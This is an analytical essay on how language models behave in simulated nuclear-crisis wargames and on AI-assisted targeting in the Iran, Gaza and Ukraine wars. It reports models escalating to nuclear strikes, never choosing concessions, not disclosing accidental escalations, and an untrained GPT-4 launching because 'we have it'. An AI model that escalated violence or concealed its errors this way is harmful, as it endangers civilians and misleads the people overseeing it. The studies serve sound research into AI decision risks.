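GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the scenario that began without a crisis. An unfinished version of GPT-4, not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, did so in about 7 per cent. One of its explanations was "We have it! Let's use it." Its rate was nearly the same in all three scenarios, so the training it lacked affected nuclear use far more than the crisis did.

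### Payne's tournament

In 2018 Payne doubted that leaders' fear during the Berlin and Cuba crises was a weakness. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he simulated nuclear crises between three language models, which have no such fear. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. They played two states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one stronger in nuclear weapons and the other in conventional forces.

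Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed an escalation ladder. Eight were concessions, the most extreme being complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The top ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration to an attack on the enemy's capital and population.

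Payne added accidents to represent friction. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps. The program told that model the increase was accidental but showed its opponent only the result.

| Model | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war |
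|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | Once |

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices. The models sometimes used less violence than in the previous turn, but they never accommodated the other side or withdrew.

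In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited attack on a military target. In 76 per cent, a side went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. The first figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because Payne counted every action at or above the step for a limited strike, and two of the higher steps are threats. A model that jumped from a tank offensive to threatening cities would count as having used nuclear weapons.

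All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which both sides were told that the enemy was about to strike first. The other two cases were accidents. GPT-5.2 had ordered a final warning in one game and, in the other, several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule raised the warning by one step and the strikes by three, and both became attacks on cities.

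Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, or 86 per cent, but that figure mostly reflects the rule that gave each nuclear action a chance of an accident. The models averaged about 13 nuclear actions per game. If the chance were 10 per cent per action, 75 per cent of games of that length would have at least one accident, and if it were 15 per cent, 88 per cent would.

Payne invited the models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In this way, friction can add to violence rather than restrain it.

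After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated on its next turn in only a quarter of 268 cases. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but at the lower nuclear steps it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust.

The tournament results only slightly support Payne's earlier expectation that AI would favour the attacker. The side he named as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models.

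### When there is no next turn

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models. Its opponents learned that it would not respond forcefully and took territory from it turn by turn. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the average score of its actions on Payne's scale more than doubled. One game was a race for mineral deposits that whoever led on turn 15 would win outright. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", made a limited nuclear strike and won.

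This resembles Clausewitz's explanation of why real wars stay below the extreme. He thought a state holds something back because it expects a later decision, and that pauses let a general repair his mistakes. A deadline removes both reasons, because a player that is behind on the last turn gains nothing by saving its forces and will have no chance to correct a mistake. GPT-5.2 cannot panic, so its change of behaviour suggests that calculation alone can both produce this restraint and end it.

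The deadline also made the opponents' past behaviour a misleading guide to their next moves. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 on the second-last turn and needed a lead of 5 to win outright. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Clausewitz expected opponents to moderate their efforts by judging each other on past behaviour, but GPT-5.2's past behaviour was a good guide only while it still had turns left.

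The evidence for this is thin. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2 were bound to win six of the twelve games, the chance that it would lose all four open-ended games would be about 3 per cent. But two of its wins came in games where an accident turned its last move into all-out war. If it would have lost both without the accidents, the chance rises to 14 per cent.

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. Claude's and Gemini's average actions were about as high with a deadline as without one. Claude did worse under deadlines largely because it lost all three of its games against GPT-5.2, which had become a more dangerous opponent.

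The deadline scenarios also described higher stakes. One included a warning that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation, and another that defeat would mean the end of the regime. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. But he reports that in earlier rounds, when the program did not enforce the deadline in the first-strike scenario, GPT-5.2 held back despite the same warnings. This suggests that the deadline itself made a difference, though he doesn't say how many such games there were.

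### How the rules favoured escalation

Payne's scoring gives territory to whichever side chooses the higher action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that makes a concession therefore loses ground unless its opponent concedes more. Dead civilians and ruined cities do not count against the winner. If only one side launches an all-out attack, it can win at once, ending the game before the other retaliates. The two sides destroy each other only if both launch on the same turn.

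These rules meet two of Clausewitz's three conditions for an extreme war, because a single blow can settle the contest and its result is final. A real attacker would have to fear the retaliation Brodie described, so a model that played Payne's game well might be a terrible adviser in a real crisis.

The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario they said that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. People might also have refused to make concessions after reading this, but Payne did not have any play the same game. They might not have been much more restrained than the models, since the human groups in Schneider's wargames chose nuclear attack more often than any government has.

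The rules can't fully explain the results, because different models behaved very differently under them. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns and never went beyond the lowest nuclear step.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate so readily because of the texts they learn from. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar about the academic literature. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by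 training a model on different texts.

Payne looks instead at the later stage of training, when people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. He suspects that this training gave GPT-5.2 a restraint that lasts until defeat looks certain. Panda and Reddie reverse his argument when they say he blames this training for escalation. The unfinished GPT-4 in the earlier study is better evidence for Payne's view, because it had no such training and launched far more often.

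One objection to reading too much into Payne's results is that games between models produce data about models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. This is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude about wars that people still run. But someone who wants to know what happens when a government hands decisions to a model needs data about models, and these games can provide it if they resemble the task the model would be given.

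### Experts and the models that imitated them

*Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compares language models with human players, which Payne's tournament did not do. In the 2024 version, 107 national security experts in 21 teams played a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately, each simulating the discussion and decisions of a whole team. The teams first advised the president on rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and killed Chinese sailors, and had to plan what to do next.

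Across the two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose 8 about as often. In the first move, GPT-3.5 chose more often than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically, while GPT-4 tended to use it only for targeting. Both models tended to choose an order to hold fire unless fired upon. A simulated team that combined this order with automatic fire would be delegating the decision to shoot back to the weapon in advance.

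Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but they found no clear pattern in the second. Payne cites their work as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, a stronger claim than these results support. The game had no nuclear option, and both models are now old.

The simulated discussions may matter more for Clausewitz's theory than the models' choices. Real advisers disagree, and their disagreement is part of his non-conducting medium. The simulated advisers kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the team's decisions. A government that replaced its advisers with one of these models would lose their disagreement as well as the delay of human discussion.

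### Changing the instructions

If a model escalates because of its set-up, a different set-up might restrain it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this with a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran the game ten times with each change.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
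|---|---|
| Adding a short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Asking the model to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Making its choice of words less random, by half | 38% |
| Making its choice of words almost predictable | 48% |
| Asking it to write about de-escalation before acting | 57% |

Telling the model about escalation had little effect, but when it had to write out ways to de-escalate, nuclear strikes fell from about six in ten runs to none. Although escalation scores still rose over the 14 days, they ended about 40 per cent lower than without that instruction.

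Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. They regard their experiment as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the earlier ones. But its average escalation score before any changes was 6.4, lower than the 9.8 for GPT-4 and 20.9 for GPT-3.5 that Rivera and colleagues reported in the same situation. If the scores are comparable, the test was easier than they thought.

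They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost every time to a less restrained one. A cautious instruction is a form of political control set in advance, but a government that writes one in peacetime might delete it when its model begins to lose.

Small changes in wording can also unintentionally make a model less restrained. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make the final move in an imaginary contest for a resource. Their side had nuclear weapons, the other had none, and a launch would win immediately. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention casualties or ethics in the instructions.

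In the scenario where its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none when Touchent put the same question in Japanese. When he added a sentence to the English version telling the model to reason only in English, the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. When the sentence specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. Officials who tested only one version could easily approve a system that behaves quite differently once someone edits its instructions.

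### What moves a model towards war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) measured which facts about a war affect a model's answer. He described five possible interventions, including a pre-emptive war and the invasion of a breakaway island, and set seven details of each to high or low. This gave 128 versions of each case, or 640 in all. He gave each version to GPT-4o mini 100 times and asked it to rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100.

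The average answer was 35. Strong public support raised it by about 26 points, and good odds of victory by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9, heavy losses among the invading troops by 8, a severe economic shock by 7 and heavy civilian deaths by 6. When public support was strong and the odds of victory were good, the model could favour war even if the other factors weighed against it.

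The comparison between benefits and harms depends on the values Chupilkin chose. Good odds meant at least a 70 per cent chance of victory, and poor odds at most 30 per cent. But "low" civilian deaths could mean as many as 5,000, and "high" began at 10,000. A choice between 100 deaths and 100,000 might have affected the model's decisions much more.

In one of the seven details, the model read either that its opportunity to act was closing soon or that it would stay open for a year. The closing opportunity added only about one point for GPT-4o mini. When Chupilkin put one of the five cases to four other models, it added 19 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and less than 2 for each of the rest. As in Payne's tournament, time pressure had a large effect on only one model. The Claude result is hard to trust, though, because the same model became less willing to invade when victory was more likely,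 and Chupilkin thinks it may have struggled with the scenario.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of single questions. It had 151 scenarios, about half of them crises that might escalate, with different real countries in the leading role. Eight models answered every version five times. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent.

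On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding a warning that the state's survival was at risk and a mention of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

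Many of the answers changed when the researchers asked again. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer using such a model for decision support would normally ask once, and could not know that the next run might have recommended something far milder.

GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

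| Study | Situation | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Separate questions about different crises | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Games without a deadline | Reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Reached it in every game |
| Touchent | One last move, with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

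Some of the gap arises because a game involves many decisions. A player that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its decisions would use them at least once in about a third of games lasting 20 turns, and if both players behaved this way, it would happen in more than half. A low rate on single questions therefore doesn't show that a model would rarely use nuclear weapons if it made decisions throughout a crisis. The rest of the gap must come from the scenarios, the rules and the wording, so a single figure for how often GPT-5.2 "goes nuclear" would not mean much.

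The range of available answers also affects the results. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 questions about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation. A list that offers only cooperation or refusal leaves out that option. Payne's models, by contrast, could choose from eight kinds of concession and used none, so a lack of options can't explain his result.

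The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have released stronger ones since. Rivera and colleagues found large differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates for any one model are weak evidence of how its successors will behave. Findings that recur across several generations, such as the sensitivity to wording, are more likely to apply to newer models.

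### Machine speed in a turn-based game

None of these experiments rewarded speed. Payne's program waited each turn until both models had finished, so a slower model was at no disadvantage. GPT-5.2 could reason for as long on the last turn as on the first. The deadline it faced tested what happens when a decision is final, not what happens when a model has too little time to think.

The games remove physical delays as well as human hesitation. Rivera and colleagues assumed that every action took effect immediately, so even a fleet would arrive at once. In a real war, most such delays would remain even with faster software. When a simulated war escalates, the lack of travel time may be part of the reason.

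A researcher could test the effect of speed by letting one side move several times for each move by the other, or by allowing human supervisors to stop their model only every tenth turn. In the games so far, no supervisor could step in. Payne's open-ended games lasted about 22 turns on average. Those turns could represent three weeks in which a government could overrule its model, or 22 seconds, less time than the fall in share prices took in 2010. The models would have played the same moves either way, because the rules don't depend on how long a turn lasts.

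## Observed wars with AI-assisted targeting

Governments in three recent wars used software to help choose their targets, but unlike the models in those simulated crises, they could run out of fuel and had to face voters. Israel used such software in Gaza from October 2023, Ukraine in its defence against Russia, and the United States and Israel in the war they began against Iran on 28 February 2026. This section covers how far AI shortened the strike cycle in each war, whether aims and violence widened as a result, and who limited or stopped the fighting.

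### Tempo and scale

Tempo is how quickly a force gets from finding a target to striking it, and scale is how many targets it strikes. Commanders and journalists often treat the two as one thing. Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, relates them when work is flowing steadily:

targets struck per hour = targets in preparation at once ÷ hours spent on each

Suppose a headquarters always has 100 targets in preparation and spends ten hours on each, so it strikes ten an hour. It could reach 100 an hour by spending one hour on each target, or by keeping the ten hours and preparing 1,000 targets at once. The second method needs ten times the staff, or software that does the staff's work, but it doesn't reduce the time people have to think about each target.

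Harm to civilians depends on the number of strikes and the average number of civilians each one kills. If a force halves the deaths per strike but carries out five times as many strikes, it kills two and a half times as many civilians. War aims can vary independently of both numbers. A government might strike 10,000 targets just to reopen a shipping lane, or only ten to overthrow a regime.

### Maven and the first day in Iran

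American forces planned their strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by Palantir. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then suggests which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with what weapon, and an officer can act on the suggestion by clicking on a screen. In late 2024, Anthropic's language model Claude was added to the system, which let officers generate lists of targets, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

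Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, said in March that AI tools could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. According to DefenseScoop, he named no particular system and added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Maven as cutting hours or days of planning to minutes. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. That is at least 400 times faster, but the warnings help crews avoid missiles rather than select targets.

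The best figure on labour savings predates the war. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. By Little's law, a saving of that size could multiply the number of strikes even if each target took as long to process as before.

O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The White House counted more than 13,000 American targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If roughly 1,000 of those were struck on the first day, the pace then dropped by about two-thirds, to an average of about 320 a day.

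The first day is weaker evidence of machine speed than it seems, because its scale came from earlier planning. Central Command had spent decades compiling lists of fixed targets in Iran, and a government that chooses the date of a war can prepare many strikes beforehand and launch them together. Maven's speed probably mattered more in the following weeks, when officers had to find moving launchers and decide what to hit again.

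In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst Arquilla divides the day by about 500 strikes and gets just under three minutes per strike. The White House count would give about four. These figures are the average gap between strikes, which equals the time a person spent reviewing each target only if one officer checked every target in turn. Fifty officers sharing 340 targets would have about seven each, and could spend more than an hour on each one in an ordinary working day. Neither Arquilla nor the White House says how many reviewers there were. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time to review each target was "exceedingly small", but gave no number.

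### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media gave a total of 182. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school stood beside buildings used by the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once belonged to their base. Satellite images had for years shown dividing walls, a separate entrance and a playground.

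Officials first blamed people, telling The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, agreed. The compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance from a list that military lawyers check. Analysts had failed to notice the changes in the images, or to enter them in the targeting database. Reviewers would have looked at the target again a day or two before the strike, but the old record gave them little reason to doubt it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare images pixel by pixel and an internet search would have found the school.

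Later reports blamed haste as well. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases carried warnings that some intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's summary in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), officials listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some analysts had spotted the changes, but nobody entered them in the main database. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says Bloomberg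 also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a person had still made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Human error explains why the record was wrong, but an error can stay in a database for ten years without leading to any deaths. Haste helps to explain why nobody stopped the strike that relied on it. If Maven did recommend the school, it used information that people had failed to correct, and people then approved the recommendation. AI's share of the blame remains uncertain, partly because the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Better software might have caught the error, as Albergotti argues, but so might a reviewer with fewer targets to check.

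Reviewers were under pressure to hurry because commanders wanted a great many targets ready for the opening attack. The compound at Minab could not move, so the target itself gave little reason for haste, though an extra day of checking would have reduced the attackers' surprise at that one site.

Clausewitz thought that time restrained war partly because it let commanders notice and repair mistakes. The American military had plenty of time after Minab. It had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school, an American official told the Associated Press (2026), and within a week the first two stages of its damage assessment pointed to American responsibility. The third stage is usually a full review of the intelligence, but by Cohen's account it had not begun by early July. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that might have helped officers who were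 still launching strikes. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was in "damage control", while another official said a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. By September Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That month a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, as Global Issues reported in *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

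### Why 13,000 strikes did not settle the war

Arquilla argues that AI-aided air power failed in Iran for the same reason air power failed before AI. Bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself. The United States flattened North Korean cities but only fought to a draw, and it lost in Vietnam after dropping more bombs on the North than had fallen on Nazi Germany. Air force generals told him they hoped AI would finally make this kind of bombing work. He thinks AI is far more useful to troops and ships in direct contact with the enemy.

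Events since February mostly support him. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and Israel on the first day of the war, and named Khamenei's son as supreme leader within nine days. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Gulf. By June, Turse could argue in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (2026) that the United States had achieved none of President Trump's stated goals. Cooper says his forces met their military objectives in under forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Both claims can be largely true, because Cooper is counting destroyed equipment and Turse is judging political results.

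Schmitt, writing in Just Security, is more sceptical and warns against crediting or blaming air power alone in a war that also involved a naval blockade, sanctions and diplomacy. He argues, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), that the United States failed to exploit the tempo and scale of its first strikes and so gave Iran a chance to recover and adapt. Writers on hyperwar could use this argument to claim that the attack fell short because people interrupted it.

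But Schmitt also explains why a longer attack might not have reopened the strait. Iran only has to keep shipowners afraid. To use invented numbers, suppose owners refuse to sail if the chance of being hit is above 1 per cent, and Iran's full force could hit 20 per cent of ships. Destroying nine-tenths of that force might cut the risk to 2 per cent, and the strait would stay closed. An attacker could therefore destroy nearly everything on its target list without getting what it wants.

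By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their designated targets. A target list runs out sooner when a force strikes faster. A government can always lengthen the list by deciding that power stations or bridges now count as targets.

Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) described this confusion before the war began. It distinguishes efficiency, which means saving time and labour, from efficacy, which means achieving the purpose of the war, and illustrates the difference with a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours slow. Targeting software represents the enemy as things that sensors can detect and contains nothing about why he is fighting or what would make him stop.

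### Who paused the war on Iran

The main decisions appear in Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, and in later news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 21–26 March | Trump threatens to hit Iran's energy infrastructure within 48 hours, then postpones the attack by five days and again by ten |
| 8 April | The two governments agree to a two-week ceasefire |
| 12 April | Trump announces a naval blockade after talks in Pakistan fail |
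| 18 June | They sign a memorandum that begins 60 days of negotiation |
| Late June | They exchange strikes, then agree to halt |
| 8 July | The United States strikes 80 targets, Iran attacks 85 American sites, and Trump says the ceasefire "is over" |
| 19 August | Trump announces a campaign of economic pressure |
| 8 November | Trump calls new attacks "highly unlikely" if talks make progress |
| 1 December | Trump says the United States no longer needs an agreement |

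Political leaders made all of these decisions, usually over days or weeks. In March Trump extended a 48-hour deadline to more than two weeks, and the ceasefire came almost as soon as the extended deadline expired. Software that could prepare a strike in minutes did not force him to order it. This war lasted long enough for someone to guide it, as Clausewitz claimed wars do.

Guidance did not always mean moderation, since the same president ordered the opening attack, imposed the blockade and ended the ceasefire. His aims also did not grow steadily with the number of strikes. Early in the war he said there would be no deal short of "unconditional surrender", according to a headline in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Within weeks, Israeli television reported that his government had sent Iran a 15-point peace plan. The killing of the supreme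 leader, about as ambitious as any act of the war, came on the first day, before fast targeting could have raised anyone's aims.

AI could still have influenced the decision to start the war, by making it look easy to win. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised an "AI-first" strategy that would bring a new era of American dominance. Feldstein says leaders had faith in speed and were surprised when the war did not justify it. If that faith helped persuade them to attack, AI affected the start of the war more than its later course. Nobody has published evidence from inside the government that would show whether it did.

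In the exchange of 8 July, American forces still had Maven but struck only 80 targets, less than a tenth of the number on the opening day. Technology alone therefore does not determine intensity. The target list was nearly empty by then, so this rough comparison does not show how much of the fall was political.

The war spread across the region, though at a pace Clausewitz would have recognised. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, joined on the third day, and the Houthis in Yemen joined after four weeks. American voters took longer still to respond. Trump and his vice-president accepted that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the elections of 3 November. Five days later, Trump said that new attacks were unlikely. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) describes this remark as his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert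 another major round of fighting. No settlement followed, and in early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than at the start, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army had used AI to find targets in Gaza before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Its Gospel system, Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year and that the new system had produced 100 in a day. If the system kept up that rate, the army would produce more than 700 times as many targets a year. With only about one new target a week, an army could not bomb hundreds of buildings a day for long, however many aircraft it had.

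In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that early in the war the army largely treated Lavender's output as if a person had made the decision. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The army knew from a sample check that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

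At 20 seconds each, ten officers could review all 37,000 names in about 21 hours. At an hour each, they would need about a year of ten-hour days. A list of that length is of little use to a force in a hurry unless the reviews are very short. If the error rate held across the whole list, the system misidentified about 3,700 of the people on it. The army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, so these figures do not measure deaths.

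The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the requirements of international law and Israeli orders.

Both sides accept that the system existed and that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about how carefully that person reviewed the target. Abraham's sources were anonymous and described their own units in a particular period, so the 20-second reviews they described may not be typical of the whole army. The military's statement describes its rules, and officers under pressure do not always follow rules. Records of how long each review took and how often officers rejected targets would largely settle the dispute,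 but Israel has not released any.

The army also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks it was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in one on a senior commander. The military denied having such a policy towards its targets' homes. If the reports are right, Lavender supplied the names, but commanders multiplied the harm by raising the limit, which they could have done without AI. Arquilla blames the deaths of tens of thousands of civilians partly on people deferring to the software, the automation bias that the aircraft experiments measured. The reported limits suggest that commanders' decisions also contributed.

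The number of available targets also depended on such decisions. American commanders in Iran ran short of targets even with Maven, whereas the Israeli army could add thousands by treating low-ranking fighters as worth bombing.

Within days of an attack that killed about 1,200 people, Israel's government resolved to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force. It did not need software to adopt that aim, though a longer target list may have helped it keep bombing. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde point out that in 2025 Hamas had still not capitulated after more than a year and a half of AI-assisted targeting. Negotiators arranged the pauses in the fighting: a one-week truce in November 2023 in exchange for hostages, a ceasefire in January 2025 that Israel broke off in March, and another in October 2025 after strong American pressure. The bargaining took months, and the bombing was heaviest in the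 first weeks.

### Fast drones and a slow front in Ukraine

In Ukraine, small drones can find a soldier or vehicle near the front and strike within minutes. So far, AI has mainly taken over steering in the final attack, after a person has guided the drone towards the battle and picked out a target. This lets one operator oversee several drones, which matters to Ukraine because, as Arquilla notes, it has thousands more drones than trained operators.

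The software also takes over if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Losing the signal used to be a form of friction that prevented attacks, because the drone would crash or drift away. Now the operator delegates the last few seconds to the software in advance, and the drone can carry on to the target.

Machines are less good at finding targets, and hiding from them still works. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may well do better.

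Yet the front in Ukraine hardly moves. According to Arquilla, Russian troops have gained less ground per day over the past year than the British did on the Somme in 1916. The British advanced about ten kilometres there in 141 days, or roughly 70 metres a day.

Fast strikes are one reason the advance is slow. Suppose an armoured vehicle needs 20 minutes to cross the open ground in front of a defended position. If the defenders need 30 minutes to organise a strike, it gets across. If they can send a drone every five minutes, they have three attempts before it arrives, and if each has an even chance of success, only one vehicle in eight survives. The attackers can use equally fast drones, but a soldier who stays in a covered trench is much harder to see, so faster strikes on both sides favour the side that can keep still.

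The slow front fits Clausewitz's claim that defence is stronger than attack. Drones have increased the defender's advantage by making attackers more exposed, whereas Payne expected AI to shrink that advantage. Russia has also had this advantage when defending, as when Ukraine's offensive stalled against prepared Russian lines in the summer of 2023.

Mines, artillery and shortages of infantry also contribute, and people still fly most of the drones. The war therefore provides better evidence about cheap sensors and accurate weapons than about AI. The balance could shift if drone swarms could reliably find hidden soldiers, because defenders who could no longer hide would lose much of the benefit of staying put.

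A war can have a static front without being limited. Russia set out to subdue all of Ukraine in February 2022, long before AI guided many drones, and it has kept bombing cities far from the front even in weeks when its infantry gained almost nothing. Outside governments have set some of the limits on the war. Until November 2024, for example, the United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia, partly because it feared how Russia, a nuclear power, might respond.

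### Automation on one side

Tempo, scale, civilian harm and aims moved separately in these wars.

| | Iran | Gaza | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Hours or days of planning cut to minutes, by American accounts | Approvals of about 20 seconds reported; Israel says analysts examine each target independently | Minutes near the front |
| Number of targets | Over 13,000 in 38 days, then far fewer | Very high from the first weeks | Very high, but mostly single soldiers and vehicles |
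| Harm to civilians | Severe at Minab and elsewhere | Tens of thousands killed | Heavy, including in cities far from the front |
| War aims | Broad at first, then shifting | Broad from the first days | Russia's were broad before AI had much part |
| Main limits on the fighting | Leaders' decisions, voters, a shrinking target list | Hostage and ceasefire deals, American pressure | Strong defences, fear of nuclear escalation |

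There is no good evidence that faster targeting led a government to expand its war aims in any of the three wars. There is better evidence that AI let governments with broad aims strike more targets, but we have no Gaza war without Gospel or Iran war without Maven to compare against.

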